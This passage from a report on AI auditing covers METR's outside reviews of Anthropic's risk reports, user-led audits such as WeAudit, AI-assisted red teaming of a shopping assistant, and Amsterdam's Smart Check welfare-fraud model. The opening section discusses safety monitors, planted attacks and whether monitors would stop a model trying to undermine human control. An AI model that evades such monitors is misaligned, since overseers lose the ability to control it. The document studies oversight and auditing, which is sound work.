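An outsider can also bring its own evidence. In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own test results.

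METR's access has varied from one review to the next. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts along with other material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the misalignment review, announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Jurkovic and colleagues had begun their work under the older terms.

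For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR received a private version of the report and extensive other data from Anthropic. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is itself a control, since it is meant to prompt action before the danger is acute. If managers don't notice that a model has crossed it, they have less time to act.

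The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), used the same high level of access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe where the redactions mattered. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. So although METR had seen far more than the reviewers of the misalignment section, its readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

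An outside review can be useful before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the fourth of the test incidents described earlier while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic might have found the case eventually, but staff looked again because they had to show the company's records to someone else.

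In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, doubts that outsiders can yet verify companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra argues that the claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove, and that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra would rather see outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies.

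Cotra's objection applies less to ordinary controls. With access to the records, METR could establish whether Anthropic's monitors were running all year, how many planted attacks they caught and how quickly staff responded to an alarm. METR would still have to judge whether the same monitors would stop a more capable model that was trying to evade them. It can publish that judgement, but Anthropic's managers and board decide whether to go ahead with the model.

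## Users as testers: methods and results

The product manager, the security specialist and the internal auditor examine the housing association's repair service as part of their jobs. Tenants know the service from typing the messages and waiting for the plumber. In a user-led audit, ordinary users choose what to test and decide what counts as a failure.

### What users notice

A Polish-speaking tenant knows several ways to say that the heating is off, including some that no translator would choose for a test set. Tenants also use the service in ways its designers didn't plan for, such as asking whether the plumber is still coming. Because they use it in daily life, often on a phone, they run into failures that a tester at a desk would miss, such as a photo that won't upload.

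Experience also affects which comparisons people think to make. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tester from Pakistan who asked an image generator for pictures of Pakistani people. The tester saw nothing wrong at first, but the pictures were clearly of lower quality than those of Indian people. An expert could have made the same comparison, but would have needed a reason to pick those two nationalities out of thousands of possible pairs. The paper also cites a study in which people with disabilities reviewed generated images and found that disabled people mostly appeared as sad, lonely wheelchair users.

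Users may also worry about different harms than developers do. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies try to make AI responsible. One survey it covers found that the American public gave more weight to transparency, accountability and privacy than AI practitioners did. If only developers write the list of risks, they may leave out some that users care about.

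Tenants usually can't tell whether the model, the dispatcher or the calendar caused a delay, but their reports give a specialist somewhere to start.

### Six activities

IndieLabel (Lam and colleagues, 2022) was an early tool for user-led audits of software that detects toxic comments. The user rates a small sample of comments, and IndieLabel estimates how they would rate the rest, based on the ratings of people with similar judgement. The user can then look for kinds of comment on which they and the detector disagree. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) credits Lam and colleagues with showing that people without technical training can investigate a whole system if they have help forming hypotheses and collecting and presenting evidence.

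IndieLabel works on an existing set of comments, but a generative model can produce a new output for every request. WeAudit is a method and website for testing models that turn text into images. It divides an audit into six activities: explore, inspect, reflect, report, discuss and verify. One user does the first four, and other people join for the last two. Anyone can return to an earlier activity when they have a new idea.

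The housing association could adapt the method and let tenants send invented messages to a copy of the repair service. A tenant would choose what to try, for example "no heating, baby in the flat" in English and then in Polish. WeAudit's users can compare the results of two requests side by side, and those who don't know where to start can look at examples from earlier expert audits.

The tenant then sees that the service has labelled the English message urgent and the Polish one routine. One pair could be a fluke, so the tenant tries several more.

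To reflect, the tenant asks whether the difference matters, and to whom. When the WeAudit researchers watched 11 users test an image generator, nearly all the users needed prompting to draw on their own lives at this point. The website's examples therefore end by inviting users to think of similar harms to themselves and people they care about.

In the report, the tenant describes what happened, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the service should have done instead. The suggestion is useful even if nobody adopts it, because it often makes the complaint clearer. WeAudit's form also lets users tick a box if the problem concerns their own identity or people they know. One practitioner liked this because it would help the company weigh a report without collecting detailed personal data.

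Other tenants discuss the report, and one might add that Polish messages about leaks get the right label, which narrows the search to messages about heating. Practitioners who saw the WeAudit discussions also valued expressions of surprise as a sign of what to fix first. The researchers warn that using surprise this way may have more to do with avoiding bad publicity than with helping the people harmed.

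Finally, in WeAudit, people who didn't write the report verify it by saying whether it is clear and whether they understand why its author considers the output harmful. Their answers don't establish how often the failure happens. For the repair service, the auditor would also need to repeat the messages and check the dates of real repairs.

Deng and colleagues tried WeAudit with 45 students at an American university, who tested the image generator Stable Diffusion for 40 minutes and could then discuss their findings online for three weeks. The students wrote 164 reports, and 17 of them posted 62 comments. The researchers paid 84 people, recruited through a crowdsourcing site, to help with verification. They also showed the results to 10 practitioners who evaluate generative AI in industry, and the practitioners found the reports useful.

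About 74% of the reports compared the results of different requests, which suggests the side-by-side view helped. But no group of students worked without WeAudit, so the study can't show how much difference it made. Students who looked at more examples reported more problems for each request they tried, but they may have been more diligent, and some of their reports were close variations on the examples. One student looked at an example about "professional" and "unprofessional" hairstyles and immediately submitted a report on professional and unprofessional portraits.

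### Reports from daily use

The WeAudit students deliberately looked for failures, whereas Ojewale and colleagues asked 26 American college students to use ChatGPT as usual for two weeks and report any conversations they thought worth reflecting on. A browser extension, MonitrLLM, let them submit a whole conversation, say what they had wanted from it, describe how it went and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. They submitted 206 reports, of which the researchers could analyse 194.

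The average rating was 4.19, but in 45 of the conversations (23%) the student's notes or rating showed that something had gone wrong. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, gave the conversation 4 out of 5, and noted that about 10% of the answers were inaccurate. Someone who saw only the rating and the transcript would probably have counted that conversation as a success.

Students reported a failure in 30% of conversations with follow-up messages and 12% of those with a single exchange. A product manager who takes long conversations as a sign of interest could therefore overlook failures. The most common failure, in 15 of the 45 cases, was that ChatGPT misunderstood the request and the student had to rephrase or redirect it. Long conversations don't necessarily cause failures, since people write again when the first answer is no good, and difficult tasks take longer.

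An auditor of the repair service could likewise look for tenants who reported the same fault more than once. The log might contain three correctly labelled requests from a tenant whose boiler nobody has repaired.

The students chose what to report, so the 23% does not measure how often ChatGPT fails in general. Ojewale and colleagues suggest also collecting a random sample of conversations from people who agree to it, so that researchers can compare the sample with the students' reports. They acknowledge that they wrote the form's questions themselves, although a community that tests a system should help decide what to measure.

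### Teachers in Hawai'i

Hawai'i requires its public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many teachers there already use AI to plan lessons. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four one-hour workshops with 22 teachers from O'ahu. The teachers looked at real outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini, talked about what worried them and designed tools for finding problems.

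One of the outputs was a maths puzzle about picking pineapples, meant for children in Honolulu. Most of the teachers found it offensive, because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawai'i. A general test for toxic language would probably not flag it. Other teachers described AI answers that mixed up traditional stories, or told Hawaiian history from the point of view of the United States government.

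The teachers' designs also differed from ordinary fact-checking. One group wanted to see who wrote a source, who taught that person, and who taught that person's teacher. They explained that a proverb can have several interpretations, so they decide whether to trust an interpretation by asking who it came from. Others wanted to see which perspectives an answer includes and leaves out, or to have a way to flag bias that their pupils could also use. Zhao and colleagues proposed a system based on these ideas but did not build or test it, so the study can't show whether the tools would find more errors.

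The teachers did not all recognise the same errors. In one workshop, some saw nothing biased about the pineapple puzzle. When the researchers showed that group a faulty picture of an *'ohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, the teachers said they had never heard of the stamp. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop rejected the picture and expected many new teachers from the mainland to use it without questioning it.

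So an auditor who recruits "teachers in Hawai'i" may miss the people with the relevant knowledge. In the proposed system, any teacher can flag an output, and a more experienced member of the community then reviews it. The housing association could likewise let any tenant question a Polish label and ask a fluent speaker to check it.

### Testers with AI help

Ordinary users have limited time and may run out of ideas. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help. They asked 71 students on a course at an American university to make a shopping assistant fail, for example by recommending something unsafe, inventing product details or ignoring a budget. Most had never done red teaming. Each student had 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without, and about half had the AI help first.

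Three AI programs helped the students. The first suggested messages to send, such as a question about supplements from someone whose mother can't afford her medication. The second read the finished conversation, flagged possible failures and gave each a severity level. The third drafted the report. The students could ignore the suggestions, dismiss the flags and edit the draft.

| Measure | Without AI help | With AI help |
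|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attempts by all students | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Mean number of attack strategies per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Attempts that students rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The average success rate more than tripled with help, but only 30 of the 71 students did better. Six did worse, and the other 35 had no success either way.

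Some students seem to have learned from the suggestions. In the sessions with AI help, messages that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time, compared with 4.4% in the sessions without it. The program's own suggestions succeeded 19.1% of the time, though the difference from 12.9% could be due to chance. A few students felt that the suggestions also limited them, and one noticed writing in a similar style after using several.

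A bigger problem is that the students themselves decided whether an attack had succeeded, and in the sessions with help they did so alongside a program that flagged failures in 275 of the 310 attempts. For 96% of those 275, the student's report gave the same category of failure as the program, and for 81% the same severity. Yet the students counted only 51 attempts as successful, so they must have kept the program's category for more than 200 attempts that they themselves judged unsuccessful.

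The students also submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. One admitted that with AI help, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Longer reports are therefore not proof of more careful testing.

Some of the rise from 4.0% to 14.2% may have occurred because students with help were more willing to call something a failure. Park and colleagues suggest asking experts to judge the conversations without knowing which students had help. In an ordinary audit, testers could write down their own verdict before they see the program's. Using a different model for the help would also be sensible, because a model used to audit a close relative may share its blind spots. In this experiment, the shopping assistant and the programs all ran on versions of Gemini 2.5, now an old model.

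### What practitioners need from a report

Park and colleagues then interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems in e-commerce and asked them to work through the students' reports. The evaluators found a summary of failures useful, but it did not give them enough information to act.

Practitioners wanted to know what the testers had covered. Five failures in five attempts are more worrying than five in 500, so the record has to include the attempts that didn't produce a failure. One practitioner also asked who had taken part. Another asked whether the model or a missing filter had caused the failures, since different teams might have to fix them.

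They also wanted to be able to repeat a successful attack after a repair, so the company needs the exact messages in order, the context, and the tester's reason for considering the answer a failure. An engineer can do little with a tenant's report to the housing association that "Polish doesn't work", but with the two messages, the two labels and the model version, the engineer can run the same test after every update.

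The programs that helped the students also needed checking. The practitioners asked when the suggested attacks were last updated and whether they were becoming repetitive. If a company finds fewer failures in June than in May, the shopping assistant may have improved, or the program that flags failures may have changed. Park and colleagues therefore recommend recording the versions of both the assistant and the flagging program.

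The four practitioners disagreed on what to look at first. One put severity before frequency, while another would escalate any failure involving privacy or fairness, however rare. A report with only an overall score would not have satisfied either of them.

### Whether a broader pool finds more

WeAudit, MonitrLLM, the Hawai'i workshops and the shopping experiment show that users can find or recognise failures. None of them gave users and experts the same system and the same amount of time, so they don't show that users find more failures than experts or find ones that experts would miss.

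*STAR* (2024), a method from Google DeepMind for red teaming language models, compares groups of testers. Members of a demographic group carry out half of the attacks that concern that group and outsiders carry out the other half, so researchers can see whether belonging to a group helps someone find harm against it. Two people label the results, and an arbitrator joins in when they disagree. The method also matches the people who judge the results to the group or field concerned, which matters because finding a failure and recognising one may take different kinds of knowledge. Because the comparison is between insiders and outsiders, it can't settle whether ordinary users do better than professional testers.

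There is better evidence that having many testers helps. Without AI help, the students who tested the shopping assistant tried only 2.5 strategies each on average, but together they tried every strategy on the researchers' list. Some strategies were very rare; only two of the 71 students, for example, asked the assistant directly for private information. A random group of ten students would have had about a 74% chance (61/71 × 60/70) of including neither of them.

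Having many testers doesn't guarantee varied reports, though. In the WeAudit study, race and gender accounted for 69% of the tags that students used to describe the affected groups. Nobody submitted a report that combined education with disability, or sexual orientation with age. Forty-five students who have seen the same news stories may look for the same problems.

These studies give an auditor good reason to include users with different backgrounds, but the auditor can't tell from them how many users to recruit or which specialists they could replace. The housing association could learn more from a small trial in which ten tenants and two professional testers try the same copy of the repair service, with each group given the same total number of hours. Other people would then judge the reports without knowing who wrote them, and count the serious failures that only one group had found.

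### How companies involve users

According to a review of industry practice by Deng and colleagues, practitioners before 2022 saw the value of involving users but rarely did it. Since 2023, more companies have asked users to take part in testing, auditing and red teaming. Customer service staff also pass on problems that users report.

Most of this involvement is still indirect and late. User researchers usually speak to users and then report to developers, typically after the company has settled the main features. A researcher might condense "I sat in the cold for nine days" into "some dissatisfaction with response times". Tenants who test the finished repair service can report a wrong label, but it may be too late to ask whether a routine job should wait four weeks.

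The review describes several obstacles. Companies often rely on support channels and product research that weren't designed to detect unfair treatment. Limits on collecting demographic data make it hard to recruit people from particular groups. Managers hesitate to show unfinished features to outsiders, and staff who want to involve users often don't know whose approval they need.

Many of the reviewed studies recommend involving users earlier and more continuously, with a budget, dedicated staff and a clear process for making decisions about what users find. Some researchers propose review boards with outside members, but such boards are still rare and often lack authority. A company could start more simply by letting testers talk directly to an engineer and telling the testers afterwards what it changed.

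The review's findings may be somewhat out of date because it covers research up to August 2025, most of it about older kinds of AI. Its evidence comes mainly from interviews with practitioners. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia.

### Recruiting, paying and protecting testers

The 142 people who tested systems for the WeAudit, MonitrLLM and shopping studies were all students at American universities. Deng and colleagues chose students for the WeAudit study partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an early version of the tool. That is reasonable when researchers are testing a tool, but an audit of the repair service needs tenants as testers.

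Open volunteering won't bring in a fair cross-section of tenants, because those who answer an online invitation are probably the ones who find the online form easiest. The association could also recruit through tenants' groups, by phone and in Polish, and it would need other ways to hear from people who never use the service. During the audit, it could show testers which topics few people have tried. WeAudit has such a display, and 12 of the 45 students said it had encouraged them to explore neglected topics. One practitioner suggested paying testers a bonus for exploring them.

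The WeAudit researchers and the people they hired to verify the reports found dozens of them hard to interpret, even though the reports followed a structured form. One reason may be that the form never asked students to imagine a specific use for the images. Readers can't easily tell who a picture would harm without knowing whether it will appear in a school textbook or a private chat. Asking who was trying to do what with the images would help. Some practitioners also wanted testers to rate the severity of the problems they reported.

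On average, about 80% of the people verifying a report understood why its author found the output harmful. In a few cases, however, the whole research team understood the report but most of the checkers did not, so a majority vote would have discarded it. The researchers suspect that these reports came from members of groups with few representatives among the checkers. An auditor can avoid losing such reports by reading the discussion as well as the votes, and by asking someone with the relevant background to look at any report that checkers disagree on.

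Testers also do a lot of work that doesn't appear in their reports. The WeAudit students tried an average of five sets of requests for every report they submitted, and some who submitted few reports wrote ones that practitioners singled out as valuable. Paying per report would put such careful testers at a disadvantage. Practitioners worried that some people would only pretend to explore if they were paid for their time instead, but supervised sessions of a fixed length would largely solve this.

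Pay varied widely between the studies. The teachers in Hawai'i each received a $40 gift card for a one-hour workshop. The MonitrLLM students entered a raffle for six $50 gift cards, an average of about $11.50 each for two weeks of reports. A raffle may be acceptable for a small academic pilot, but a company that uses the findings to improve its product should pay testers properly.

Some testing is distressing because testers may have to read hateful text, look at violent images, or think up harmful requests themselves to provoke a failure. AI suggestions could spare them from thinking up some of those requests, but Park and colleagues designed theirs mainly to widen coverage, and testers still have to read the replies. WeAudit's form lets users mark reports that contain violent or graphic images, so others can decide whether to open them.

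Testers can also choose the work that suits them. Seven of the nine most active commenters in the WeAudit study had submitted only one or two reports, and several said they preferred reviewing other people's findings. An auditor should tell testers in advance what they might see and let them stop without losing their pay. Most test messages for the repair service will be harmless, but a tenant who has lost a relative to a gas leak should not have to write messages about gas.

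## People subject to the system: consultation, representation and power

Unlike a tenant who tests the repair service, many people affected by an AI system do not know that it exists and cannot send it a message. Suppose the housing association also uses a model to predict which tenants are illegally subletting their flats, and sends an inspector to those with the highest scores. Tenants type nothing into this system and never see its output. A tenant who is inspected may assume that everybody gets a visit, and so has no reason to complain about a score.

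Even a tenant who hears about the scores can't test them, because the model uses the association's own records and nobody outside can submit an invented household to see how it scores. Tenants also depend on the association for their homes, so some will keep quiet about a system they dislike.

Professional investigators also have trouble getting information about government algorithms. Feathers (2023, *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*) reports that Rotterdam officials accidentally sent journalists key information about the city's welfare-fraud algorithm, and that most municipalities disclose less.

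### Ways to include people

The cheapest way to consult affected people is to ask them what happened to them. An auditor can draw a random sample of inspected tenants from the association's records and interview them, preferably without association staff in the room. The tenants don't need to understand the model to explain what an unnecessary inspection cost them, such as a day's wages. But the auditor decides what goes into the report, so the tenants have no direct influence on the system.

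Complaint records take even less work to collect because they already exist. Amsterdam's city government, for example, answered councillors' questions about how the welfare department handled reports of discrimination (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020). An auditor can use such reports to decide where to look. A small number of complaints proves little, because people complain only if they know that something went wrong and feel safe saying so.

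An impact assessment can include a workshop. The organiser invites perhaps a dozen people from the groups the system would affect, describes the planned system and asks what could go wrong. Participants can add to the assessment's list of harms while the design can still be changed. The organiser has to pay for a facilitator and the participants' time, and someone has to report the results to the decisionmakers.

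Members of a standing advisory council serve for years, so they can learn how an organisation works and notice when it breaks a promise. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology suggested using such councils to represent affected communities in risk assessments.

Amsterdam had a Participation Council for people on welfare. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015) set its rules. The council had up to 15 members. At least a third of the seats were for welfare clients speaking for themselves, and the rest were for client organisations, with one seat each. The city executive appointed the members, normally from the council's own nominations. The council could give advice unasked, and the executive had to weigh it explicitly but could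 reject it. When the city requested advice, the council had four weeks to respond, with one possible extension of four weeks. The city provided a secretary, offices, a budget and an expense allowance, and promised that membership would not harm anyone's position with the welfare department.

Rotterdam's Algoritmeadviesraad, an advisory council on algorithms, consists of academics, who can question a model's design but have no mandate from the people it scores. The sponsor's question can also limit what a council discusses. In Klankbordgroep Digitale Ethiek's *Inzet AI-assistent voor gespreksverslaglegging wijkteams Amersfoort* (2025), a digital ethics group advises the city of Amersfoort on an AI assistant that would write up conversations between care teams and residents. The city first asked how to give residents enough trust to consent. Someone who thinks the assistant shouldn't be used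 in these conversations would have to start by rejecting that question, although the city also asked about unwanted effects.

Citizens' panels bring in members of the wider public, often chosen by lot. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, describes European Commission panels that work in groups of about 12 and in full sessions before making recommendations. Fontes and Jansen (2025), in *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities*, argue that public participation lets people deliberate on values and trade-offs. But a panel drawn from the whole population will include few people subject to a particular system. About 35,000 people in Amsterdam, roughly 4% of the population, were on welfare at the end of 2024, so a random panel of 50 residents would include about two of them.

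Amsterdam has also tried cheaper forms of consultation. It sent a 15-question survey on algorithms to 200 randomly selected members of an existing panel, according to Openresearch.amsterdam. In April 2023 it held a 90-minute "citizen conversation", which the site describes as a trial run. Both mainly covered algorithms in general and how residents wanted to take part, so neither gave residents much chance to change a particular system.

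Worker representatives are the obvious choice to speak for employees whom a system monitors or scores. If the association's software times its plumbers, a union representative can object on behalf of them all without naming the one who complained. The law and their agreement with the employer determine what representatives may see and block. Representatives may also want something different from other affected people. Plumbers might ask for longer appointments, while tenants want earlier ones. Some unions also speak for people outside the workplace. FNV (2021), a Dutch trade union, argued in a joint letter that prejudiced treatment of citizens is unacceptable even if no one wrongly loses a benefit because of an algorithm.

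Civil-society organisations appoint themselves as auditors and, like other uninvited auditors, have limited access to records. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, used freedom of information requests to ask ten municipalities for all their impact assessments and bias analyses of algorithms. Amnesty International spent about two years, from May 2022 to April 2024, studying Denmark's welfare algorithms, and GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that a contractor withheld information, citing confidentiality.

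These organisations can go to the press or to court without risking their own benefits or homes, and they can work with people who do face that risk. EDRi's *Fighting for algorithmic justice* describes how Bits of Freedom worked with affected people and professionals to look for ways to hold Amsterdam accountable for its Top400 project, which used predictive policing on young people.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

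Amsterdam tried several of these methods on one system, and outsiders could later examine the results. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, investigated it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw and published the findings in June 2025. The main article is available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

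When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, which can delay payments. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more faulty applications and save €2.4 million a year.

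Amsterdam officials knew the danger because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud in a scandal that involved algorithmic risk profiles. The city therefore chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and, eventually, age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

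City staff presented the plan to the Participation Council in the autumn of 2021. According to *Slimme Check* (Openresearch.amsterdam, 2024), the city's account of the consultation, staff explained the model's purpose, data, variables and bias analysis. Two more meetings followed. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, told journalists, "We distrusted it from the start."

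In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's summary, members considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. They also objected to processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and to using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control. In its letter, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3% and called the algorithm disproportionate.

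The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved it.

In May 2022 the city's analysts tried the model on recent applications. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The analysts also tested the caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

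To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data. They gave less weight to faulty applications from people with a non-Western nationality and more weight to faulty applications from people with a Western nationality, and did the opposite for sound applications. The gap between Dutch and other applicants almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

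The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot. One councillor, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the council was "being informed" when it should have had a say. During the spring and summer, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, the reverse of its first test. The gap between women and men was 22%, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

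The accounts differ on how well the model worked. The journalists found that it led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Openresearch.amsterdam says that it appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. The main article describes such a check, but Lighthouse Reports' methodology says the model had replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If the model had replaced it, both verdicts depend on comparisons between different groups of applicants.

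The city called its bias analysis inconclusive, which may be fair for a pilot of this size. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 100 of 800 men and 122 of 800 women, which is 22% more women than men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. But the city had promised to prevent discrimination, and it couldn't use an inconclusive result to show that it had.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city on its AI systems for years, recommended in early November 2023 that the city stop the pilot. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended it later that month. The project team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

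### Whether a model is fair and whether to use one

The analysts and the Participation Council were largely answering different questions. The analysts asked whether the model treated groups equally, and the answer depends on the measure used, as in the COMPAS dispute. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
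|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures, but harsher on Dutch applicants by the measure in the third row, because flags on them were more often mistaken. When the share of applications that deserve investigation differs between groups, a model that wrongly flags anyone can't equalise all four measures. The city chose the measure in the second row, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

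That choice was defensible, but it was about who should bear the harm, so welfare recipients had as much reason to take part in it as data scientists. Measures also miss groups that nobody thinks to include. The city, for example, had not checked whether applicants had children. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting the data by nationality widened the gap.

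Only some of the Participation Council's objections concerned fairness between groups. The city could meet the one about age, for example, by removing a variable. The objection about proportionality would apply even to a model that treated all groups equally. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, the city processes the personal data of 970 honest people in every thousand to find the other 30. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is worthwhile, and no bias test can settle it. The same is true of de Zwart's question about why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

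The pilot supported the council members' fear of discrimination, although the bias ran in an unexpected direction. Their argument about proportionality would have been just as strong if the results had shown no bias. Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city couldn't rule out discrimination, so his decision left open whether an unbiased version would have been acceptable.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that abandoning the model sent applicants back to caseworkers whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process was discriminatory and says the council had always told the city so. As with the Allegheny tool, an auditor needs to compare the model with both the existing process and alternatives, including investigating fewer people. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed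 it several times.

The public record also remained incomplete. In September 2025, *Researchworthiness*, the Smart Check entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, still described the model as more equal and more effective than the existing process. It marked the system as out of use but didn't give the pilot's results.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's design for health data

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, tried to give affected people a fixed role in a decision. Its *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) sets out a process for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a planned collection of scans from across England's National Health Service (NHS). Companies and researchers would have to complete the assessment before they could get the scans to build or test AI.

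The applicants begin with an internal exercise that takes three to five hours. They describe the best and worst outcomes, both when the system works and when it fails, and rank the possible harms by importance, urgency, difficulty and how easily someone would detect them. They send the results with their application to a data access committee for screening.

Next, the NHS AI Lab holds a workshop for each remaining project. Patients and members of the public discuss the possible effects with help from facilitators and independent experts, while the applicants listen. A rapporteur appointed by the NHS writes a separate report, which the participants check. The applicants revise their assessment, and the committee uses it and the report to decide whether to give the applicants the scans.

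Successful applicants have their assessments published with a contact for questions. They revisit the assessments after two years, or sooner if the product or its users change significantly.

The separate report is the best part of this design, because it prevents applicants from leaving out awkward objections. Applicants also have a strong reason to take the workshop seriously, since they need the data. The Ada Lovelace Institute contrasts its process with a data protection impact assessment, which one legal or data team usually writes and nobody has to publish. The Institute's process also covers people whom a system may affect even though their data isn't in it.

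Only the committee can refuse access, so patients still don't make the decision. They join after the applicants have chosen the project, and the body that runs the workshop exists to speed up the safe and ethical adoption of AI in health care. Unsuccessful applicants don't have to publish anything, so the public might never learn of an objection that stopped a project.

The institute published its design before the platform existed, and stressed that somebody would have to test it. October slides by the NHS AI Lab (2022) describe a trial under way since the spring. Neither organisation appears to have published an evaluation, so it is unclear whether a workshop ever changed a decision about data. An auditor could usefully copy the process, but there is no evidence yet that it prevents harm.

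### Participation without power

Some critics argue that participation can make things worse by legitimising a decision that participants couldn't influence. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) call this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They distinguish between participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and warn against presenting the first two as the third. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) caution in *Power to the People?* that organisations can co-opt participation for their own ends. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* that most of the AI projects they examined consulted people without sharing decisions about what to build.

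Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said at the National Academies workshop that even projects that involve frontline workers and community members rarely give them a say in how to measure the system's success.

Amsterdam could truthfully say that it had consulted welfare recipients, even though they had told it to stop. But the consultation did change the model, and it put the objections on record for journalists and councillors to find. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the Participation Council would ever have supported the project. He may be right, but that is also a reason to ask what the consultation was for. If the city had already ruled out stopping, it should have told the council's members that it wanted advice only on the model's variables.

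One reply to the critics is to involve people earlier. The Participation Council saw the plan about two years after work began, when proposing to spend the money on something else already meant objecting to a colleague's project. In 2026 the Hogeschool van Amsterdam, a university of applied sciences, presented a handbook with a method for residents to contribute ideas, help with design and take part in decisions throughout development.

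Pay matters too. Members of the Participation Council received only an expense allowance, but Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening geldelijke voorzieningen externe commissieleden* (2023) set pay at €315 per meeting for ordinary members of the Personal Data Commission, one of the bodies that approved Smart Check. Organisers also need to check that paying people on welfare won't reduce their benefits.

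People who object to a system also need evidence, and privacy law may prevent them from seeing individual records. Lighthouse Reports got around this by designing its own tests, which the city ran on the real data and returned the totals. An advisory council with a budget for an independent statistician could do the same. But the method was slow, the journalists had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

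Advice would be harder to ignore if decisionmakers had to publish a response to each objection. Amsterdam's executive had to weigh the council's advice, but outsiders could not easily check whether it did. In a published response, the executive would have had to explain why a 3% fraud rate justified screening everyone, and anyone could then have compared that explanation with the results of the pilot.

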